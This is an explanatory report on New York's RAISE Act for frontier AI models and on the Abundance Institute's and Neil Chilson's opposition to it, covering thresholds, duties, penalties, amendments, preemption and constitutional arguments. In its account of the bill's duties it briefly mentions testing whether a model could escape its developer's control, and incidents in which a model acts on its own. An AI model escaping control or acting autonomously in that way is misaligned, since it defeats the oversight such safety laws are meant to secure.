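# The Abundance Institute and the opposition to New York's RAISE Act

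## What did the RAISE Act require when the Legislature passed it?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the AI models that require the most computing power. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. The Legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it to follow a California law, SB 53. Investors, trade groups and policy researchers were among its opponents. One opponent was Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies. He signed a letter against the bill in May 2025, with a note that his affiliation did not imply the Institute's endorsement.

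Bores's bill went to an Assembly committee on 5 March 2025, according to Plural Policy's bill history (2025), and Gounardes introduced the Senate version on 27 March. Both followed SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 after strong opposition from Silicon Valley. Bores told Pluribus News that the New York proposal was "a simplified and streamlined bill" aimed at the same problem.

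The first draft of the bill had four main requirements, and amendments removed two of them, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). One would have made developers hire outside auditors and send yearly reports to the state attorney general. The other would have protected employees who warned about risks. Bores's office took the view that New York's labor law already provided most of that protection. Amendments also removed a clause in an earlier print that put duties on companies that were only setting out to train a very large model. The last changes came on 9 June, after the letter that Chilson signed and three days before the final votes, so some of what critics attacked in May was no longer in the bill that passed.

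### Which companies the bill covered

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal values, through an enormous number of arithmetic operations, until it produces useful outputs. The industry calls the processing power this takes "compute." Under the passed bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), both the number of operations and the cost of the compute determined which models and companies were covered.

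The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. Both conditions had to hold, although the automated summary on BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) page joins them with an "or". The definition also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which developers train a model on a larger one or on its outputs, often to make a small, cheap model. A model distilled from a frontier model
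 counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. An earlier print from the New York State Senate set no minimum cost for distilled models, so any model distilled from a frontier model would have counted.

"Compute cost" covered only the final training run, priced at average published US cloud rates at the start of training, as the developer reasonably assessed them. It excluded salaries, data, failed runs and preliminary experiments.

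The duties applied to a "large developer," meaning a person or company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Accredited universities were exempt to the extent that they were doing academic research. A company that bought the full intellectual property rights to a frontier model took over the seller's duties.

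Suppose a startup spends $20 million on a single final training run and a laboratory spends $300 million on one. Suppose also that a dollar buys 10^18 operations, so that the bill's two main figures, 10^26 operations and $100 million, are equivalent.

| Test in the passed bill | Startup, $20 million | Laboratory, $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | No (2 × 10^25) | Yes (3 × 10^26) |
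| Compute cost of the model above $100 million | No | Yes |
| If distilled from a frontier model, compute cost above $5 million | Yes, if the $20 million went on distillation | Not needed |
| More than $100 million in total on training frontier models | No | Yes |
| Large developer, with duties under the bill | No | Yes |

The startup would not be covered even if it spent its whole $20 million distilling someone else's frontier model. It would have made a frontier model, but its total spending would be $80 million below the threshold. The laboratory's coverage is less certain than the table suggests. If it spent $210 million of its $300 million on experiments and only $90 million on the final run, it would have no frontier model and no duties. Falling prices would have the same effect, since a run of 10^26 operations that cost $99 million would not be covered. A reader of a post by the AI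 commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noticed this possible loophole soon after the bill passed.

MultiState expected the bill to reach OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and few others. That makes it hard to sustain the charge by Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, that the bill was "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, answered that not one of the 9,000 would have to do anything. Under the bill's text, he was right about any startup below the thresholds. The bill could conceivably affect startups indirectly, for instance if a large developer kept a model they depended on out of New York, but that is a different objection and needs its own evidence.

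### What the laboratory would have had to do

Most of the duties depended on the bill's definition of critical harm, which was narrower than press summaries usually conveyed. Critical harm meant that at least 100 people died or were seriously injured, or that financial and property losses reached $1 billion. A large developer must have caused the harm, or played a material part in making it possible, by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The harm also had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

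So a billion-dollar fraud in which swindlers used a chatbot to write their letters would probably not qualify, because it involves no weapon and people direct it throughout. When another person's act came between the model and the harm, the developer was responsible for the harm only if its activities were a substantial factor, the act was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

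With that definition in place, the $300 million laboratory would have had these duties:

- Before deploying the model, write a safety and security protocol and put it into practice.
- Publish the protocol and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The laboratory could black out trade secrets, private data and details that might endanger the public, but on request it had to show officials everything except what federal law required it to withhold.
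- Keep the full protocol, and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the testing procedure, until five years after the model's deployment ended.
- Put in place appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- Not deploy the model at all if doing so would create such a risk.
- Review the protocol every year, and publish it again after any material change.
- Report each safety incident to the same two state offices within 72 hours.
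- Make no knowingly false or materially misleading statement in any of these documents.

The protocol had to describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm, including cybersecurity good enough to hinder theft or misuse by sophisticated attackers. It also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance and detail how the laboratory would test the model. The tests had to cover whether the model could be misused or modified, escape the control of its developer or user, or be used to build another frontier model in a way that raised the risk. The bill prescribed no particular test or passing score, which left the laboratory considerable freedom but some doubt about what was enough.

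The ban on deployment was the strictest provision. MultiState described it as covering models that the developer itself determines to be too dangerous. The enacted wording has no such qualifier, so the attorney general could have argued in court that a developer had judged wrongly. The bill did not define "unreasonable risk", and the meaning of "deploy" was open to dispute. Mowshowitz took it to mean giving outsiders access, but the definition began with "to use a frontier model" and made exceptions only for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so on its face it covered a company that ran a model purely for its own business.

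Safety incidents included any known critical harm and four kinds of lesser event: a model acting on its own without a user's request; theft, leak or malicious use of the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work); a critical failure of technical or administrative controls; and unauthorized use. These lesser events counted only if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". An AI agent that deleted the wrong folder would not normally meet that test. The report had to include a date, the reason the event qualified, and a short plain description. Mowshowitz drafted a two-sentence sample to show how light the burden was, though deciding within three days whether an event qualified would be harder than writing the report.

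Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. Civil penalties depended on the severity of the violation, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, and a court could also order the developer to comply. For the laboratory in the example, those maximums are about 3 percent and 10 percent of its training costs. They did not increase with the damage done. The attorney general could act before a disaster, because an inadequate protocol was already a violation. The bill gave private citizens no new right to sue and did not change other laws, including ordinary liability for injury.

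The bill applied to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, a clause that mattered greatly to the later argument. Few large developers would want to give up New York customers, and MultiState expected the clause to create a national standard in practice.

### The sponsors' case and the votes

In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, a statement issued on the day of the vote, Gounardes (2025) asked, "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" According to the statement, many large AI companies had already promised to write safety plans, but no law held them to it, and a legal duty would ensure that "no one has an incentive to cut corners or put profits over safety". The argument is about competition as much as danger, because a company that keeps a voluntary promise takes on a burden that its rivals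 can avoid.

On the Senate floor, Gounardes stressed how few systems were at issue. He told colleagues that the bill was about "the most expensive technology being created right now", not everyday chatbots. He called it a first step and predicted that it would be the "first law in the country to require these safety plans", but California's SB 53 became law first, that September. He also went further than his evidence when he said that the technology was already "fully capable" of creating chemical and biological weapons, according to the transcript of the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025). His own press release more carefully cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

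In August the sponsors also pointed to the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI, which Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had just signed. In a joint statement, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, they said the signings showed that the RAISE Act was feasible and exposed the "absurdity" of the arguments against it (Gounardes, 2025). The signings are good evidence that large companies can accept duties of this general kind, but they do not address the objection that a single state is the wrong body to impose them.

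Both chambers passed the bill on 12 June 2025. The Senate vote was 58 to 1, according to the official transcript. Senator Jeremy Cooney cast the only vote against and gave no explanation on the floor. Mowshowitz breaks the Senate vote down as 37 to 1 among Democrats and 21 to 0 among Republicans, which matches the official total. Two Republicans, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo, were among the bill's sponsors. Mowshowitz's tally for the Assembly, which is not the official roll call, is 119 to 22, with Democrats voting 95 to 0 in favor and Republicans 24 to 22.

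When New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act, Congress was considering federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. A budget bill that had passed the House of Representatives contained a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Less than three weeks after the New York vote, the US Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, as The Markup (2025) reported.

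### From passage to the governor's desk

A New York bill can pass both houses and then wait months before it reaches the governor. The state constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, or thirty if the Legislature is out of session. That period starts only when the Legislature delivers the bill, and the constitution sets no deadline for delivery. MultiState explains that, by long custom, lawmakers wait until the governor asks for the bill. Governor Hochul had used this custom before. The Legislature passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, and she requested the bill and vetoed it on 22 December. The RAISE Act waited 180 days. Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025) page dates its delivery to 9 December 2025.

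The wait gives the governor time to bargain. Under a practice unique to New York, the governor can agree to sign a bill in return for a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first. The changes may correct a detail or remove most of the bill's substance. The Legislature doesn't have to pass the second bill after the governor signs the first, but it has never broken such an agreement. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any earlier governor, on about one in seven bills sent to her.

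Bores was counting on this in November 2025, when he told Tech Brew (2025) that the governor was not limited to "a binary choice of signing or vetoing" and that formal talks on amendments would begin soon. For opponents, it meant that the lopsided vote in June had not settled the bill's contents. The chapter amendment that followed in the New York State Senate repealed the whole article the Legislature had passed and replaced it with a new one.

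## Did the Abundance Institute itself oppose the bill, and on what grounds?

The opposition on record is from Neil Chilson, who signed the May 2025 letter as an individual. His employer, the Abundance Institute, did not sign it. Web and news searches turned up no statement on the bill in the Institute's name, but they do not rule out one on its own website.

### The Institute and Chilson

Chris Koopman, a lawyer, founded and runs the Institute. He was previously executive director of the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, according to the center's *Christopher Koopman* page. The University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* describes a team of 12 that works mainly on AI and energy and makes its case to the press and in state capitols. The Institute's model is the early World Wide Web, which grew quickly with little regulation.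 "We advocate for the businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet," Koopman told the university.

The Institute's finances are only partly public. Civic Intelligence, which compiles nonprofits' tax filings, lists a 2024 filing from North Logan, Utah, with revenue of $7,096,663 and assets of $1,532,853. Those totals do not show who gave the money. LittleSis' *Neil Chilson* page, part of a watchdog database, calls the Institute "Koch-backed". Chilson once worked at Stand Together, a philanthropic network whose grantmaking arm is controlled by Koch Industries affiliates, according to LittleSis. His former job makes the label plausible, but it is not evidence that the network gave the Institute a grant.

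Chilson is a lawyer and computer scientist. He practiced telecommunications law before joining the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and antitrust agency, in 2014. There he advised the acting chairman, Maureen Ohlhausen, and became chief technologist, according to *About Neil* (2025), a biography in the congressional record. He then went to Stand Together and to Koopman's old center in Utah. Aspen Digital's *Neil Chilson* page lists him as a founding member of the Institute, so his opinions are better evidence of its position than a junior employee's would be.

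### What his signature establishes

The letter, R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), went to the Legislature's four party leaders on 12 May. Eight organizations signed it: the Chamber of Progress, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Business Software Alliance, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), Engine, NetChoice, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom. Chilson is the only individual signatory. His name and title carry an asterisk, with a note that the affiliation is "for identification purposes only" and does not imply the organization's endorsement. Because the letter nevertheless opens with "We, the undersigned organizations", a quick reader could easily count the Institute as a ninth.

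The note is weak evidence that the Institute disagreed with him, because its staff used such disclaimers routinely. Chilson and Smith (2025) put the Institute's name at the head of *Comment on Request for Information*, a submission to the federal government, and still wrote that the views were their own. Chilson (2025) did the same in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee that April. Given the Institute's mission, and Chilson's testimony that overregulation was the biggest threat to competition in AI, it would be surprising if his colleagues had favored the bill, but this is an inference. The other signatories left a much clearer record. CCIA wrote to Assembly leaders again on 3 June in its own name. Hedger (2025) asked Governor Hochul on NetChoice's behalf to reject the bill in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*.

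It is also unclear how much of the letter's wording is Chilson's. CCIA's website lists it as a Chamber of Progress coalition letter, and his signature shows only that he endorsed its arguments.

Those arguments concerned the bill as Gounardes and Bores had introduced it in March. The Assembly printed an amended version on 16 May, four days after the letter, according to Open States' *A 6453* (2025), and the final changes followed in June. Several of the changes addressed objections in the letter, though the timing does not prove that the letter caused them.

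### Review before release

The signatories mainly objected that the bill set up a "pre-deployment regulatory regime," which would slow a field that advances through rapid testing and refinement. The burdens they cited were a yearly independent audit and the possibility that developers would need "affirmative approval" before introducing or significantly updating a model.

Neither the March text nor the passed bill required a developer to get approval before deploying a frontier model. The developer had to send its safety and security protocol to the attorney general before deployment, but it did not have to wait for an answer. The ban on deploying unreasonably risky models also left it to the developer to judge the risk first.

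The March text from the New York State Senate did require an annual audit. A large developer had to hire a third party to check its compliance, give the auditor unredacted documents, and publish the report with appropriate redactions. The report had to assess the company's internal controls, identify any violations and carry the lead auditor's signature. The yearly schedule began when the law took effect or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer, so no model release depended on passing an audit. The passed bill dropped the audit and kept only the developer's own annual review of its protocol. A follow-up bill described in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) would require independent, state-licensed audits.

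The signatories also expected the burden to fall hardest on "upstart model developers", and pointed to New York's more than 2,000 AI startups. Chilson had explained why in his April testimony, drawing on George Stigler's work in economics. Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* argues that established firms use political influence to obtain rules that keep rivals out. Chilson added that legal and administrative costs weigh most on companies with the fewest resources.

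Encode, an advocacy group that backed the bill, published a point-by-point rebuttal of such objections. On this point, it replied that small startups were exempt and would benefit from knowing that the models they built on were safe. The exemption is a strong argument, because Stigler's mechanism depends on small firms bearing the cost.

The signatories' argument still has some merit for companies just above the $100 million threshold. A company that had spent $101 million would have had the same duties as one that had spent billions, and a protocol probably costs the smaller company a larger share of its budget. The March text also had the clause, later removed, on companies that were only setting out to train a very large model. It required them to write and publish a partial protocol before training began, but only if they planned to pass the same threshold.

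### Responsibility for other people's misuse

The signatories wrote that the bill would hold developers responsible for harm done by third parties, including those who built applications on top of a model. They compared this to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident on the road.

The March text gave them some grounds. It attributed a harm inflicted by another person to the developer if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely", whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. If someone used a model to plan a chemical attack that killed 100 people, the test depended on how much the model had helped. The passed bill's stricter test required foreseeability, which answers much of the complaint about unpredictable users.

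Even in March, this test was part of the definition of critical harm and did not make developers pay for the damage. The attorney general could seek penalties for breaches of the bill's duties, such as failing to put appropriate safeguards in place. A developer that met those duties would not have owed a penalty simply because a criminal used its model. Gounardes's comparison with seatbelts and airbags fits the bill better than the signatories' does, because a carmaker must install seatbelts but is not liable for every crash.

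CCIA's June letter, *AB 6453* (2025), raised a more specific objection to a clause in the March text that voided contract terms shifting liability for a violation onto users. CCIA argued that the clause would especially harm open-source developers, who cannot supervise what people do with the models they release. Their licenses commonly release them from liability, and CCIA said the licenses could not function without such terms. This overstated the clause, which covered only liability "arising from a violation of this article" and left the rest of a license alone. The New York State Senate text that passed omits the clause. It also omits a provision requiring courts to look past corporate structures set up to avoid liability, and adds a sentence preserving a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

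Encode replied that developers did not have to anticipate every misuse. It said they only had to report how they were testing for a narrow set of extreme risks, much as makers of cars, drugs and airplanes assess risks without finding all of them. The comparison is fair, but Encode understated the requirements, since developers also had to implement safeguards and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The duty to hold back a model could matter a good deal for open models, because a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them if a danger emerges later.

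### Fines tied to spending

The March text capped fines at 5 percent of the total compute cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. The signatories objected that this penalized "the very resources that drive AI research and development". They also said that the bill tied fines to headcount, which was a misreading, or at least a strained one. The bill allowed up to $10,000 per employee for violations of its whistleblower protections, payable to the employee who had suffered retaliation. On a natural reading, a company with a thousand employees that punished one of them would not owe a thousand payments.

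The passed bill replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, and dropped the whistleblower section along with its penalty. The signatories got the changes they had asked for, but the effect varied with company size.

| Total compute cost of frontier models | March maximum, first / later violation | Passed bill, first / later violation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million / $15 million | $10 million / $30 million |
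| $200 million | $10 million / $30 million | $10 million / $30 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million / $150 million | $10 million / $30 million |

The old and new maximum fines are equal at spending of $200 million. Above that, the change lowered the maximum, and the reduction grew with the developer's spending. For a company that had just become a large developer, the maximum doubled. This is an odd result for an objection made in a letter so concerned with newcomers, although penalties also depended on severity, so a small company would not necessarily have paid the maximum.

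### Unproven benefits and the university exemption

The signatories called the bill premature. They argued that any sweeping regulation needs a clear goal, a rationale and a demonstration that its benefits exceed its costs, and that the sponsors had provided none of these.

Supporters answered mostly with evidence that the dangers were real. Encode cited OpenAI's warning about biological threats, the International AI Safety Report, and a California expert group that had found "growing evidence" for the risks. In *Sam Altman is Right*, the bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), later cited a statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant".

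This evidence supports having a goal and a rationale, but it does not show that written protocols and incident reports would reduce the danger. The signatories were right that nobody had made that case with numbers, though they also had none to support their own side, including any estimate in their letter of what compliance would cost. The signatories call the bill's benefits "speculative" and its harms "all too real", but the harms they list, such as companies hesitating to release products in New York, are also predictions.

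Their point about Empire AI, a state-backed AI research project with New York universities, was more of a debating point. They asked why any models should be exempt if models are dangerous. The bill never mentions Empire AI. In both its March and June versions, it exempted academic research at accredited universities generally. That exemption fits poorly with the bill's purpose, because a model from a university is no safer than an equally capable model from elsewhere. But the exemption would matter only to a university that had spent more than $100 million on frontier models, so it is weak evidence about whether the rules were worth having for commercial laboratories. Encode did not address the point in its rebuttal.

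### New York's reach and the alternative

The signatories also objected that the bill would regulate developers across the country, regardless of their location or business ties to New York. This was a reasonable reading of the March text, which had no territorial limit. The passed bill excluded developers with no connection to New York but still covered any laboratory that offered its model there. Chilson has objected more generally to state laws that affect other states. He told Nicastro (2025), in *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*, that state experiments work while they stay contained, but "once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." He gave a California privacy rule as an example.

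The letter also warned that companies might keep advanced tools out of New York. Encode answered a stronger claim, that developers would leave the state, by noting that opponents had predicted an exodus over earlier New York technology bills and none had followed. Bores made a similar case in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*. He wrote that New York imposed cybersecurity rules on financial firms in 2017 and broader data security rules in 2019, and "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware." These precedents are good evidence about relocation but weaker evidence about product launches, since delaying a release in one state costs a company much less than moving its offices.

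Instead of the bill, the signatories proposed rules against specific misuses of AI, enforcement of existing law, industry best practices and support for safety research. Encode replied that regulating users doesn't rule out regulating developers, and that prosecuting someone who has already used AI to make a biological weapon may come too late. The bill's definition of critical harm also covered models acting without meaningful human intervention, which is another reason to doubt that rules on misuse would be enough. In such a case there might be no misuser to prosecute, and the developer could be the only party able to prevent the harm. The signatories' approach makes more sense for ordinary fraud or harassment with a chatbot, and the bill did not change the laws against those.

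## Should states leave the regulation of frontier AI development to Congress?

The objection to New York's reach belongs to a larger argument, that Congress alone should make the rules for developing frontier models. Its supporters reason in four steps:

1. A developer trains a frontier model once and offers it throughout the country.
2. A state that regulates training therefore regulates a product that people in every other state use.
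3. Those people did not elect the legislators who made the rule, so the decision belongs to Congress.
4. Each state can still punish harmful uses of AI within its own borders.

Chilson's remark about fumes escaping the hood is a version of the second step. In Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, he called the result "environmental spill-over that can choke innovation across the country." He said California's privacy rule, which covers automated decision-making, forces national companies to re-engineer their products. The article's criticism of the RAISE Act came from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Rinehart counted independent audits among the bill's burdens, although the Legislature had already dropped them.

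### The January 2026 letter

On 28 January 2026, about six weeks after Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Chilson and more than 40 other signatories asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws for a limited time. Their letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), opens with "On behalf of our respective organizations" and lists Chilson as the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy. Unlike the May 2025 letter, it has no disclaimer. This makes it good evidence that the Institute itself supported temporary federal preemption, but weaker evidence of its position on the RAISE Act, because the signatories named neither New York nor any particular law.

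They argued that a few states could set national standards, which "undermines democratic accountability", and that startups cannot afford to comply with many inconsistent rules. The accountability argument applies to New York, but the argument about startups mostly does not, because the RAISE Act exempted startups.

The signatories wanted Congress to block state laws first and develop a national framework afterward, which would be unusual. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that Congress has typically set federal rules in place of the state laws it displaced. They add that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. The signatories pointed out that existing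 laws would still apply to AI in the meantime, but it is doubtful whether a court would consider those laws enough.

### Frazier's case against the bill

Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, has made the fullest legal argument for federal control. In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, published nine days before the final votes, Frazier (2025) began by questioning whether New York could administer such a law well. He thought a $10 million fine might be too small to deter the richest laboratories but large enough to ruin a smaller one. A short-staffed attorney general might go after smaller companies because the largest have better lawyers. State judges with little technical training would have to decide what counted as "reasonable protections" or an "unreasonable risk", and later courts might feel bound by their mistakes. Companies that expected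 to cross the spending threshold might also start paying for compliance early.

Frazier also warned of a shortage of qualified auditors, but the bill that passed required no audit. His point about vague terms is stronger, because researchers have not agreed on which protections are adequate.

Two weeks later Peter Salib, a University of Houston law professor who is skeptical of most AI regulation, replied in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025). He conceded that such criticisms were not exactly wrong but said they would apply to "literally any law". Every regulator has limited staff, and every fine hurts a small company more than a large one. Flexible terms can also be an advantage when nobody yet knows the best precautions. This is a fair answer to most of Frazier's criticisms, because a federal law would probably use words like "reasonable" too, and judges would have to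 interpret them. It is less convincing on expertise, since a federal agency could more easily hire people who understand frontier models.

Frazier is now a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, according to *Kevin Frazier*, Stanford Law School's biography of him for a 2026 symposium. Neither his June 2025 Lawfare article nor his statement to Congress that September mentions the Institute. He was probably appointed later, though short biographies can leave out such posts. The article is evidence of his own views at the time, but it does not show that the Institute opposed the bill.

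### Does a state law force a second training run?

Frazier took the argument further in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee on 18 September, and in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, a version for a Yale journal's blog. He wrote that training two frontier models, one for the Bay Area and one for everyone else, would be "a billion dollar undertaking", and that laboratories could not afford 50 training runs. If a laboratory changes its training to satisfy one state, it changes the model that everybody gets.

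A laboratory can publish a plan without a second training run, because writing a protocol, keeping test records and reporting incidents do not change the model. It could also use much of the same paperwork in other states.

The duties to adopt safeguards and to hold back an unreasonably risky model could affect the product itself. A laboratory might meet them by filtering requests or monitoring accounts, without retraining the model. If it had to change the model, it would probably adjust the finished one, which costs much less than training a new one.

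Even strict rules on a model's behavior would require separate models only if the rules contradicted each other. Suppose one state required a model to refuse 90 percent of the dangerous chemistry requests in a test, and another required 95 percent. A single model that refused 95 percent would satisfy both.

But then the stricter state would have decided for the whole country. A chemist in Ohio might find that the model refused a legitimate question because of a law passed elsewhere. This is the strongest part of Frazier's case, and it holds even if no one trains 50 models. It is a strong objection to rules on how a model must behave, but a weak one to a duty to publish a plan, which the chemist would not notice. The passed bill contained both kinds of rule, because its ban on deployment went beyond disclosure.

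Frazier would still let states police unfair and deceptive practices, set standards for the AI their own agencies buy, teach people to use AI, and require disclosures in particular contexts. He also suggested that states put expiry dates in their AI laws and have outsiders evaluate the results. This division of authority works well for regulating a landlord who uses AI to screen tenants, but less well for the harms that the RAISE Act addressed, where, as Encode argued, prosecution may come too late.

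### What the Constitution allows

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not unduly burden that commerce even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly prevents protectionism, such as a tax that falls only on goods from other states. Some industries also read older cases to mean that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. The RAISE Act would have been hard to defend under that rule.

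The Supreme Court rejected the broader rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was, and nearly all the pork Californians ate came from other states. All nine justices agreed that a state law is not almost automatically invalid just because it has effects outside the state.

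The decision left opponents of state laws with an argument that is harder to win. Under a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this point too, five to four, but the five disagreed about the reasons, and most of the justices supported keeping the test.

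Frazier argues that the pork case does not protect state laws on AI development. In his reading, California's law did not make farmers elsewhere change their whole production process or the product itself. "A pig is a pig," he told the subcommittee, whereas a model trained for one state's rules will differ from a model trained for another's. The difference between pork and AI is smaller than he suggests, because the pork producers also complained that they could not practically keep California's pork separate. That difference concerns the size of the burden, so it could help a company under the balancing test, but it does not bring back the rule the Court rejected.

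Under that test, a challenge to the duty to publish a protocol would probably fail. The duty costs little for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, it applies equally to companies inside and outside New York, and its purpose is to prevent mass deaths. A challenge to the deployment ban would have a better chance, especially if the attorney general used the ban to keep a widely used model off the market. The March text was the most vulnerable to a challenge because it had no territorial limit, and a state still cannot directly regulate transactions that take place wholly outside it. The bill that passed had a limit much like the one in California's pork law, which covered only pork sold in California.

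Frazier's other constitutional arguments rest more on history and principle than on current doctrine. He says that the equality of the states prevents a large state from governing the residents of a small one, and he cites *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013). But in that case the Court objected to Congress treating states differently under the Voting Rights Act, not to one state governing another's residents. He also writes that federal inaction on a national problem cannot permit state action. Ordinarily, though, states may legislate for their residents' safety unless the Constitution or a federal law stops them.

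### Was a patchwork coming?

Salib's main reply to the case for federal control was about timing. In June 2025 no state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, so the first such law could not conflict with any other. The second or third might, but he thought other states would find it easier to copy New York than to write something incompatible. If bad laws did multiply, Congress could still preempt them. Nobody had proposed a federal safety law, and the ten-year moratorium under discussion would outlast the Trump administration by years. Salib agreed that the RAISE Act might be better as a federal law with a well-funded agency behind it, but he saw no reason to reject a decent state law in the hope of a federal one.

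The evidence Fu and Phillips-Robins collected supports some of this. Forty-one states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow. For instance, 22 states banned AI-made sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. Only Colorado had placed extensive duties on developers. The three states then considering frontier safety bills had chosen broadly similar transparency rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that, as of September 2025, the feared chaos of conflicting rules had not materialized.

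They also found that model development was the strongest candidate for federal regulation. A frontier model is expensive to build, cheap to provide to each additional customer and much the same everywhere. The federal government also knows more than any state about biological and chemical weapons. They cited New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases as a rule that went beyond transparency and could add to a future patchwork of state laws.

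The history of car emissions rules suggests that state laws can bring about a national standard. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and carmakers argued that no other state needed to follow. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits, the carmakers asked for national rules. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965 and preempted state standards in 1967, with an exception for California. If states had waited for Congress from the start, the industry would have had less reason to want a federal law.

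### Federal attempts from 2025 to 2026

The moratorium that the Senate removed in July 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted or regulated AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Negotiators had shortened it from ten years to five before it failed.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so Trump told federal agencies to look for ways to challenge or discourage state AI laws. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, one of the groups that signed the May 2025 letter, reviewed the results for the Washington Legal Foundation in June 2026. He found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline, by setting up a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department had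 not published its list of burdensome state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission had not issued its policy statement.

The task force had one success. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over its AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days after that. Because the state agreed so quickly, the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat New York's law. Jung himself concluded that lawsuits can deal with only one law at a time and that broad preemption has to come from Congress.

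On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The draft included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It also imposed federal duties much like those in the state laws, including publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, and added a requirement for outside audits. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

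More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft, as Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* reported. They objected that it would override state laws on the development of any AI model without a federal framework to replace them. They were wrong about frontier safety, for which the draft had a framework, but they had a better case on other subjects. The draft's ban was not limited to frontier models, so it might have reached state laws on training with copyrighted works or images of child abuse.

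Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Trahan said it would give developers "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

| Federal proposal | State laws it would block | Duration | Federal safety duties | Outcome |
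|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | Ten years, later cut to five | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
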